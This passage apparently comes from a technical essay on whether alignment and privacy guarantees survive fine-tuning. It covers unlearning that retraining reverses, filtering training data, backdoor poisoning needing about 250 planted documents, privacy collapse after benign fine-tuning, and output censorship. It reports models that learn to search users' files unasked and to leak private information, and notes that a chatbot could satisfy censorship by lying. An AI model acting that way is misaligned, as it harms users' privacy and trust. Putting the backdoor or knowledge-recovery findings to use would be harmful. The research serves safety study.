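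Someone could still look for a condition on data that does for alignment what independence does for privacy. Write f for the update that results from training on dataset W with method T. The condition would have to guarantee that

$$\theta \in A \;\Rightarrow\; f_{T,W}(\theta) \in A .$$

Earlier researchers had suggested that harmless data weakens safety because a few unusual examples push the weights directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with that training. Avoiding conflict helped somewhat but did not come close to preserving alignment. Fine-tuning all the weights of Meta's release on these examples still left it giving unsafe answers to 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on the selection method, compared with 76% for random examples. For the version with 10,000 safety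 examples, one of the methods did worse than random selection.

A better condition for alignment may exist, but it would have to differ from independence, which depends only on how W was produced. The condition for alignment refers to the starting weights θ, the training procedure T and the contents of W together, and the experiments suggest that all three matter. The same 100 examples led Meta's release to give unsafe answers to 75% of harmful requests with one training method and 2% with LoRA. With LoRA, they also left the version with 256 safety examples at 25%, although that version had started out safer than Meta's release. No one could have predicted either difference by inspecting only the dataset.

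## What happens when the same information is hidden in one model and absent from another?

A model may fail to answer a question because its weights do not contain the answer, or because later training stops it from giving an answer that they do contain. Repeating the question does not distinguish these cases, but fine-tuning the model on something else often does, because this tends to bring back hidden answers and cannot supply missing ones. Researchers who study unlearning have made this comparison for facts, languages and whole subjects, keeping the subject matter fixed and varying whether the information is hidden or absent.

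### Testing for hidden facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had started in 1949 and the training documents had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. Formally,

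$$I(U(\theta)\,;Y) = 0 ,$$

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess. This is Cuff and Yu's limit with ε set to zero, applied to one fact instead of one record.

By the data processing inequality, if the unlearned weights carry no information about Y, fine-tuning them on data independent of Y cannot add any. Deeb and Roger turn this into a test. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. After the model has unlearned both sets, an attacker retrains it on the facts in T and tests it on those in V. Retraining on T may undo a general habit of withholding such facts, but it cannot teach the answers in V. In symbols,

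$$I(V\,;\text{retrained weights} \mid T) \;\le\; I(V\,;U(\theta) \mid T) .$$

If the model now answers questions about V, the answers must have been in the unlearned weights.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while training the model to keep its other abilities. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text in a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Each collection had 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The main results cover models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

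For facts learned in the original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, the retrained one would score about 53%. Guessing gives 25%, so it would have regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or roughly 80%, and most of the information would still have been in the model before retraining.

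The test depends on T revealing nothing about V. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented names with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on V was 31.2%, a little above chance. They had no equivalent check for the historical facts, because the model had already seen those in its original training.

They also built a model in which they knew the birthdays were still present. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it got 98% right, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%. Retraining on T brought it back to 83%. We can convert these scores into information with a standard result called Fano's inequality. If four options are equally likely beforehand, a model with accuracy a must carry at least

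$$2 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3}$$

bits about the average answer, out of a possible 2. At 35% this is 0.04 bits, and at 83% it is about 1.1. Since retraining on T cannot have added information about V, the unlearned model already held at least 1.1 bits per birthday while its answers gave almost no sign of them.

Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model new facts and then remove them may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is.

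A high score after retraining is strong evidence that the information was present, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it was absent. If a model's facts were each hidden in a different way, retraining on T might not raise the score on V. The test also does not work for broad skills such as programming, because nobody can divide them into two unrelated sets of facts.

### Later tests of unlearning

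Other researchers have since found similar recoveries. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that retraining a model on a small part of the forgotten material can bring back other parts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when fine-tuned on harmless data. The rounding experiments with the Harry Potter novels also recovered forgotten content, without any new data.

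There is some dispute about why retraining recovers unlearned facts, but the specific information must have survived in the weights either way. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that unlearning damages general concepts that many facts share, and that retraining on related text repairs them. On this account, the model was never "hiding" anything in particular. But repairing a general concept of birthdays would not supply the fact that an invented person was born in 1962.

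Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tried to measure, in bits, how much information remains after unlearning. They fine-tuned models on profiles of invented authors, then made them unlearn some of the profiles. They trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether a question concerned a forgotten author. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the original and unlearned versions shared 0.41 bits of this information after plain gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable, and 0.08 bits after RMU. For a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten profiles, the figure was 0.002 bits.

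These figures are lower bounds, and the bound for RMU may be loose. Deeb and Roger found that retraining recovered birthdays unlearned with RMU but mostly failed to recover those unlearned with gradient difference, the reverse of what the classifiers would suggest. The two studies measured different things, since detecting that a question belongs to the forgotten set is different from recovering its answer. The classifiers also read the model's internal activity, which RMU is designed to scramble, while retraining changes the weights and can undo the scrambling. Goel and colleagues say that their method cannot certify that information is gone.

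### Two models with the same answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) came close to the ideal comparison. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two assigned almost the same probabilities to the next word. Any test of their answers to such text would score the two models nearly the same.

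They then trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow as the English-only model. The three models had nearly the same outputs before this training, but only the one that had once known Korean learned it quickly.

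A developer who wants to remove an ability does not usually have a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore took models that had undergone ordinary unlearning and trained fresh networks to imitate them, a process called distillation. The fresh networks relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The information had to travel along this route:

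$$\text{forgotten data} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{unlearned model} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{its outputs} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{new model} .$$

The new model can't contain more information about the forgotten data than those outputs do. Ordinary unlearning starts from the old weights, so the information can also remain in them without passing through the outputs.

This argument gives a guarantee only if the outputs reveal nothing, and Behrens and Zdeborová found with random data that outputs can reveal a great deal. The quality of the unlearning also matters. In an arithmetic experiment meant to remove multiplication and division, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on those problems and only 62% on addition and subtraction. Distillation helped less with this teacher than with a better one.

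Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They shrink the unlearned weights, add random noise N, and train the result to imitate the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

The number α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β scales the noise. More damage makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute. The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on far more text. The repaired model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, possibly because the repair used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

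### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to keep information out of a model is never to train on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they used a list of keywords to find and remove documents about a sensitive area of biology. In one version, a classifier also rechecked the flagged documents in part of the data. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

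O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model treated with Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. They gave all the models questions from a public test of the subject. Always picking the longest option would score 46% on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. Before any tampering, filtering and Circuit Breaking were about equally good at keeping scores low. Circuit Breaking did slightly better on ordinary multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better on the harder version, where the filtered models scored no better than chance.

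Both sets of models had performed well before O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject. Fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, but Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. Irrelevant data was enough to end the suppression because the knowledge was still in the weights.

Filtering gives the removed documents the strongest possible privacy guarantee. Replacing one of them with another document that the filter would also catch would not change training at all, so ε and δ are both zero. Like any differential privacy guarantee, this one survives fine-tuning on independent data. But it covers only the removed documents, and the same facts may appear in documents that the filter missed. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the WikiText result, which is an experimental finding about these facts.

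### When new data supplies what is missing

An attacker can also fine-tune the model on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, which took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards developers added after training, but they were not immune. The new data matters here because it contains what the model lacks. The guarantee for the removed documents still holds, but it does not cover facts the model learns from other sources.

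O'Brien and colleagues point out that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing time. The public dataset they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

The effect of filtering depends heavily on whether whole documents or individual tokens are removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous subjects. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights on data filtered in each way, then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much as one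 that had learned medicine and then unlearned it with RMU, while a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

A more recent result makes it hard to defend slow relearning as a measure of how little a model knows. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made some of these documents less probable. The table gives the amount of medical text that models with about a billion weights needed to match an unfiltered model's predictions.

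| Method | Medical tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much text to learn medicine as the model with filtering alone, even though its weights depend on medical documents that the filtered model never processed. Its training seems to have made medicine harder to learn than leaving it out would have. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Its method trains on the unwanted text but tries to confine what the model learns to weights that developers can delete. After deletion, relearning took as many steps as with strict filtering.

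Predicting medical prose is probably a much easier target than answering questions about particular facts, because a model can improve a good deal by picking up the vocabulary and style. This may partly explain why the first row of the table lists only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues found resistance over hundreds of millions. It also means that "resists fine-tuning" has no meaning until someone specifies the data, the test and the score that counts as recovery.

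A model can also get the missing information from its prompt, without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer given a particular scientific abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Models with Circuit Breaking did not, because the method interferes with using the information as well as recalling it. Combining filtering with Circuit Breaking therefore helped, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

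These tests can show that a model still has some information or can regain it, but they cannot prove that it has none. A better attack might succeed where these failed, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that their results give only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. Their models were also weaker than others of that size and had no chatbot training.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Although absence is much more durable than suppression, the evidence is much less encouraging for making a model safe by filtering out every example of bad conduct. Two other research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one group's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better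 than the unfiltered ones.

The difference may be between knowledge and tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency to insult people, or to try to do whatever a user asks, does not depend on any precise fact, so a model can put it together from ordinary language. This hypothesis rests on comparing experiments that differed in their data, models and tests.

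Rathi and Radford offer a more specific explanation, which is that a model trained without medical words only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse medical questions. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, so the model has to recognise it from their combined meaning, and examples of toxic text help it learn to do that. Their results fit this explanation. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and it refused hardly any other questions. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, as one would expect if both were unfamiliar.

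Filtering by document did not have the same benefit. The resulting model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So even when the aim is to remove knowledge, filtering may produce a model that lacks information about a subject but is harder to control when that subject comes up.

Compliance with harmful requests is a tendency. Every useful chatbot has learned to follow instructions, and no filter could remove that ability without making the chatbot useless. Filtering can limit how much help a model gives once it complies, which may be very valuable, but whether it complies depends on behaviour that later training can change.

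### Two kinds of privacy

The word "privacy" can refer to a bound on information or to a property of behaviour. Differential privacy concerns training records, but an assistant that can read someone's email also needs discretion, or contextual privacy, meaning it should share information only where the social setting makes that appropriate. It may share a patient's diagnosis with their doctor, for example, but not with their employer.

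In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stay discreet after fine-tuning on harmless data. They used five OpenAI models and Llama 3 8B. The training data consisted of 3,000 invented office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, in two versions. Both versions had the same requests and equally useful replies, but in one the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative, while in the other it asked for permission first. Neither version contained an improper disclosure.

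They then tested the models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an assistant has to decide what personal information to share. After training on the first version, accuracy fell by an average of 70.2%, which would take a model from 90% of scenarios correct to 27%. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop, 98.1%. Models trained on the second version lost less than 1.5%. On another test, which checks whether a model inappropriately brings up things a user said in earlier sessions, the first version caused a smaller average drop of 15%.

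Both versions were new data about the same tasks, so novelty alone cannot explain the collapse. The models seem to have learned from the first version that they could use any information within reach, and they applied this rule in settings where it was wrong. Goel and colleagues found milder losses, of about 17% to 24%, after fine-tuning two of the models on existing collections of emotional conversations and customer-support exchanges. Fine-tuning on code that prints its internal variables for debugging had a similar effect, while school maths problems had almost none.

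Ordinary safety tests can miss this change. In the models trained on emotional conversations or customer support, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether assistants carry out malicious tasks, moved by at most 2%, and general knowledge held steady or improved. Goel and colleagues ran these checks on the models with milder losses, so the results don't show that a model could lose 70% of its discretion and still score normally on other tests.

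Choosing the data carefully reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When Goel and colleagues removed the tenth of the emotional conversations that pushed the model most strongly away from discretion, GPT-4o mini's loss fell from 24.3% to 14.9%. Mixing the two versions of the office data in equal parts reduced the loss from 98.1% to 65%. Showing a model up to 256 examples of the overeager assistant in its prompt, without changing its weights, had no significant effect.

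Suppose someone fine-tuned VaultGemma on the first version of the office data and it began disclosing private information in the same way. Google's guarantee would still hold even if the model gave its users' diagnoses to strangers. No theorem about differentially private training covers these disclosures, because a diagnosis in a prompt, like an applicant's score in the bank example, reaches the model only after the weights have changed.

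A developer could instead treat each user's mailbox as the private dataset and add noise to everything the assistant produces from it. The mailbox would then have a differential privacy guarantee that would survive any later processing of the assistant's replies. But the assistant could no longer reliably tell users the time of their own appointments. A discreet assistant would tell the patient about an appointment but not the employer, whereas under differential privacy both would get the same noisy answer.

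## Can an alignment requirement be restated as a bound on information or influence?

Developers can restate parts of an alignment requirement as limits on information or influence. For example, they can limit how much a few planted training records affect the model's later conduct, how much its answers teach someone about a forbidden subject, or how far a small change to the input can alter the output. Such limits survive some changes to the model, but none of them requires the model to behave well.

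### Limiting the influence of planted records

Anyone who publishes a web page may get text into a language model's training data. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase. A developer might therefore require that no small group of training records can make misbehaviour much more likely.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove that private training meets this requirement. The secret is whether the procedure read the clean dataset D or a version D̃ in which an attacker changed k records. Let S be the set of released models that misbehave after some fine-tuning run on independent data. The formula for group privacy then gives

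$$\Pr[M(\tilde D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

The bound holds for any such run because S is a preimage, as in the post-processing proof. If the attacker also plants records in the fine-tuning data, those records need a separate bound.

Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is negligible, and the model would misbehave with probability 1% without the planted records. Three planted records can raise this to at most e^1.5 times 1%, or about 4.5%. With eight records the limit is 55%, and with ten the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the probability. The inequality also holds with D and D̃ swapped, so an attacker with ten records still cannot make misbehaviour certain, but the guaranteed minimum chance of good behaviour is only 0.7%.

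Real attacks may involve many more records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents reliably created a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 did not. To stop 250 records from multiplying any probability by more than 10, a developer would need an ε of about 0.009, some 200 times smaller than VaultGemma's. The planted documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, so a document of average length would fill more than one of VaultGemma's 1,024-token records. Souly and colleagues did not use private training, so their results do not show that 250 documents would work on VaultGemma, but Google's guarantee does not rule it out.

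A cruder method gives a better bound when there are many planted records. It splits the data into 1,000 parts and trains on only one, chosen at random. If there are k planted records, the chosen part contains at least one of them with probability at most k/1,000, so the attacker can raise the chance of misbehaviour by at most that amount. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a more general version of this bound. The table gives the highest chance of misbehaviour that each method allows if the chance without planted records is 1%.

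| Planted records | Private training, ε = 0.5 | Private training, ε = 2 | Random 1/1,000 of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 4.5% | Over 99% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 55% | Over 99% | 1.8% |
| 250 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 26% |

The bound in the last column also survives fine-tuning, but the developer has to discard 99.9% of the data. The bound gives almost no privacy, because the model may memorise every record that is kept. But the risk from a planted record is small, because it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of having any effect.

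### Voting among models

A developer who can run many models doesn't have to discard as much data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting as the most popular way to get provable protection against poisoning. In the simplest version, the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data and outputs the answer with the most votes. A planted record affects only the model trained on its part, so k records can change at most k votes. If 60 models vote to refuse a request and 40 vote to comply, nine planted records cannot change the result.

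Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend this method to text. They distinguish stability, meaning that planted data cannot change the output at all, from validity, meaning that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is usually more relevant for a chatbot. Nobody is harmed if planted data changes the first word of a cleaning tip from "You" to "To", but a tip to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. They certify the validity of an AI assistant's choice of software tool against an attacker who alters up to 0.5% of the training data. Running all the models makes each answer slow, and they consider this an open problem.

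Suppose someone fine-tunes all 100 models separately on the same independent data. At most k of them will differ from what they would have been without the planted records, so the limit still holds. But the fine-tuning may turn a 60–40 vote for refusal into a unanimous vote to comply. The result would then be harmful, and so stable that no planted record could change it.

### What private training does in practice

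Attacks on private models have usually achieved less than the theory permits. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues altered 100 of 1,598 red wine records to try to make a private model with ε = 1 rate a poor wine highly. The attack made real progress towards that goal, but the theoretical bound, a factor of e^100, would have allowed almost any result. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound is loose because it ignores how the particular model learns, or that a better attack might exist.

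Some of the protection may not come from differential privacy. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that a tight cap on each example's effect cut one attack's success rate from 47% to 9% without any noise, and training without noise has no privacy guarantee. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that noise helped against backdoors in image classifiers, but that other settings also had a large effect. In one private method they tested, many "teacher" models vote on the training labels. They attribute much of this method's resistance to each teacher being trained on a different part of the data.

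*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied models trained jointly on many users' data. Stronger privacy always tightened the limit on how much attackers could achieve, but beyond a certain point it reduced the number of attackers that the model's individual predictions could provably withstand. This is probably because heavy noise makes a model less accurate, so its top answer has a smaller margin over the alternatives and is easier for attackers to change.

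The poisoning bound also does not guarantee that the clean model behaves well. It still holds if harmful fine-tuning data make the model misbehave with or without the planted records.

### Limiting what answers reveal

A developer may worry more about what a chatbot teaches its users than about planted records. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limit, called information censorship, on how much a conversation can increase someone's confidence in a forbidden answer.

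Let A be the set of forbidden answers to some question. Write p(a) for the probability that a user gives to answer a before talking to the chatbot, and p(a | h) for the probability after a conversation h. The expected leakage is

$$\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)} .$$

A mechanism that filters the chatbot's replies provides (k, ε)-information censorship if this quantity is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every starting belief in a specified collection.

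For example, suppose a tutoring chatbot must not reveal the answer to tomorrow's multiple-choice exam question. If a conversation raises a student's confidence in the right option from 25% to 90%, it leaks 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. The logarithm is multiplied by the student's final confidence, p(a | h), so the same proportional increase counts for more when the student ends up more confident. A ninefold increase from 10% to 90% leaks 2.0 nats, but one from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.02.

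Mutual information would add up the same terms over all four options, including the wrong ones. If the chatbot convinced the student of a wrong option, the student's uncertainty would fall by ln 4, about 1.4 nats, and this would count as a leak. Glukhov and colleagues reject mutual information for that reason, since a provider that wants to keep the right answer secret does not mind if the student believes a wrong one. Their own measure gives a leakage of zero in this case. A chatbot can therefore satisfy information censorship by lying, which many people would consider a failure of alignment.

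To show how a developer could enforce the limit, they adapt a method that N. S. Mangat proposed in 1994 for protecting people's privacy in surveys. The mechanism passes on the chatbot's reply with probability t and otherwise returns an empty string, where

$$t = \min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{worst-case leakage of one reply}},\, 1\right).$$

If a reply can leak at most 1.15 nats and ε is 0.1, the chatbot may answer only about 9% of the time. Leakage also adds up over a conversation, roughly in proportion to the number of questions if the replies are suitably independent. To keep the total for 100 questions below 0.1 nats, the chatbot could answer only about one question in 1,150.

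Honest users receive the same empty strings, so the chatbot's usefulness to them also falls to t times its former level wherever the mechanism applies. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that meets the limit causes some loss. How much an honest user can learn depends on how closely their question relates to the forbidden one. Someone asking the tutor about French verbs may lose little, while someone revising the topic of the exam question may lose a lot.

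The collection of starting beliefs also matters, because a student who has heard that the answer is the capital of Australia needs only an ordinary geography fact to work it out. If the collection includes every possible piece of outside knowledge, the mechanism has to withhold almost every useful fact, for much the same reason that no useful database can achieve Dalenius's goal.

### What censorship survives

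Later processing of the replies does not increase the expected leakage for a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The function t log(t/p) is convex in t, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Someone who reads only a summary of a conversation has a belief equal to the average of the beliefs they would hold after reading each conversation that could have produced that summary. The expected leakage from the summary is therefore no greater than from the full conversation. The same is true if someone trains another model on the replies, provided the training uses no other source of the forbidden answer.

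The bound can also survive changes to the chatbot's own weights. The 9% figure assumed a worst-case leak of 1.15 nats, and a new version of the model might leak more. However, a reply can at most make the student certain of the right answer, which would leak ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A developer who uses that ceiling has to lower t from 9% to 7%, but the limit then holds for any model behind the mechanism.

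This assumes that users can reach the model only through the mechanism. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model directly and read every reply. Information censorship therefore applies to a service. A developer who publishes weights would have to limit what the weights reveal, and leaving a subject out of the training data comes closer to this.

Information censorship also restricts only what users learn. A chatbot that insults its users or deletes their files would still get a perfect score if it taught them nothing forbidden.

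### Adding noise before the layers that change

The bank example showed that fine-tuning can break a requirement that compares a model's responses to two inputs, because the inputs arrive after the weights have changed. Such a requirement can survive fine-tuning if the input first passes through a noisy layer that nobody changes.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built image classifiers on this principle to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. The secret is whether the classifier received the original image x or an altered version x + α. If the alteration is no larger than a chosen size, the average score of each label y satisfies

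$$\mathbb{E}[y(x)] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[y(x+\alpha)] + \delta .$$

Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is 0, and the classifier gives "stop sign" an average score of 0.8 and "yield sign" 0.2. An allowed alteration can lower the first score no further than 0.8/1.65, about 0.49, and raise the second no higher than 0.33, so the classifier will still answer "stop sign". To estimate the averages, it has to process each image many times with fresh noise.

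PixelDP adds noise after an early layer of a neural network, and the amount depends on how strongly the layers before the noise can magnify a change in the input image. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so the inequality holds whatever the later layers do, as long as no connection lets the image bypass the noise. Ordinary training would make the layers before the noise magnify the image until the noise no longer mattered, so Lecuyer and colleagues hold those layers' magnification constant.

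For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they combined a small noise-adding network with a large classifier that someone else had already trained. They then fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps without changing the noise-adding network, and the inequality still held. For 60% of test images, the resulting system gave a correct answer that no allowed alteration could change. The noise lowered its ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. It could provably withstand only tiny alterations, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by a tenth of its range.

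Fine-tuning the later layers may still make the classifier wrong, since even a classifier that calls every image a speed-limit sign satisfies the inequality. Lecuyer and colleagues count an answer towards "certified accuracy" only if it is correct and stable, and an update to the later layers could reduce that figure from 60% to nearly zero. An update might also lower the score for "stop sign" from 0.8 to 0.55 and raise the other label's score from 0.2 to 0.45. The inequality would still limit how far each score can move, but it would no longer guarantee which label scores highest.

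*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* adds noise both during training and to the input, because a backdoor attack involves both planted records and a trigger. The method can certify that the model's answer stays the same despite a limited number of planted records and a small change to the image. The experiments used small pictures of digits and everyday objects, and certifying a privately trained model required training many copies of it.

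Stability to small changes is harder to justify for language. "Can I mix bleach with water?" and "Can I mix bleach with ammonia?" differ by one word, but a good chatbot should answer them very differently. A strict bound on all one-word changes would prevent this, so a developer would first have to specify which changes should not matter. Someone with the weights could also remove the noise layer.

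### Does good behaviour have an alternative to compare with?

The bounds on planted records and altered images each compare two cases that go through the same later changes. The fine-tuning is the same whether or not the planted records are present, and the later layers are the same whether or not the image is altered. In information censorship, the comparison is between what a user believed before and after the conversation. "Behaves well" doesn't specify an alternative to compare against, so a developer who wants the same kind of durability has to supply one.

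The obvious ways to restate an alignment requirement as a comparison either fail to survive fine-tuning or fail to ensure safety. A developer could require a chatbot's medical advice to be no more dangerous than a careful doctor's. Fine-tuning can break this requirement because it changes the chatbot but not the doctor. The same problem arises if the developer compares the chatbot with its own earlier version. If the developer compares it with a second chatbot that goes through the same fine-tuning, both could become dangerous and still satisfy the requirement. The developer could also require the second chatbot to remain safe, but that is a requirement on the behaviour of a single model, and fine-tuning could break it.

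People who want a safe chatbot care about what it does, and knowing that some other case would have been equally bad is little comfort to them. This is a strong reason to think that good behaviour has no suitable alternative case to be compared with.

The best case for the opposite view comes from the debate over whether companies should publish model weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a published model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology. Under their framework, an assessor specifies the threat, examines the existing risk and defences, provides evidence of added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Glukhov and colleagues also use the term "marginal risk", because their measure starts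 from what a user already believed.

Under idealised assumptions, a limit on added harm can survive fine-tuning. Let W be everything people already have, including other models, data and computers, and let V(W) be the most harm they could do with it. A model θ meets the standard if

$$V(W \cup \{\theta\}) - V(W) \;\le\; \tau$$

for some tolerable amount τ. Suppose someone fine-tunes θ using only resources in W and obtains f(θ). Anyone who has θ and W could do the same, so f(θ) cannot make more harm possible than θ did:

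$$V(W \cup \{f(\theta)\}) \;\le\; V(W \cup \{\theta\}) .$$

The fine-tuned model therefore meets the standard whenever the original does. Even replacing θ with a harmful model b does not break the standard if b was already available, because people could have used b anyway. An update that draws on something outside W, such as secret research, can still break the standard, so this result is consistent with the proof that no useful requirement survives every update. The restriction to W plays roughly the same role for added harm as independence does for privacy.

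Another, more practical argument for such a standard is that nobody can promise that a useful model will never contribute to harm. Privacy researchers faced a similar problem with databases and made progress by asking how much difference one record makes. Alignment researchers might make similar progress by asking how much difference one model makes.

However, V is far harder to determine than ε, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a model. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that their framework gives steps for assessing risk but no exact criteria for judging the result.

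Whether a model passes can also depend on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a related policy brief that allows comparison with either closed models or earlier technologies. A published model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but little to what a paid chatbot does. If each new model is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the harm can accumulate. Ten releases that each add 5% to the harm people can do would add 63% in total, even though each one passed. A fixed baseline would avoid this, but it would become steadily less relevant to what people can do.

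The calculation with V also leaves out the money, skill or data that fine-tuning may take and that most people lack. Once someone publishes a fine-tuned model, others can use it without those resources. The model can therefore add harm in practice even if the original already made that harm possible in principle. Including these resources in the calculation makes the standard more realistic, but fine-tuning can then break it.

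A limit on added harm is also a poor substitute for a requirement to refuse harmful requests. If removing the refusals from a published model is as cheap as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an assessor should score that model almost the same as a copy that never refuses. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data could improve the score much more than refusals do, because an attacker would have to find that knowledge elsewhere and train the model on it.

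## What weaker guarantees can hold for behaviour after a model is changed?

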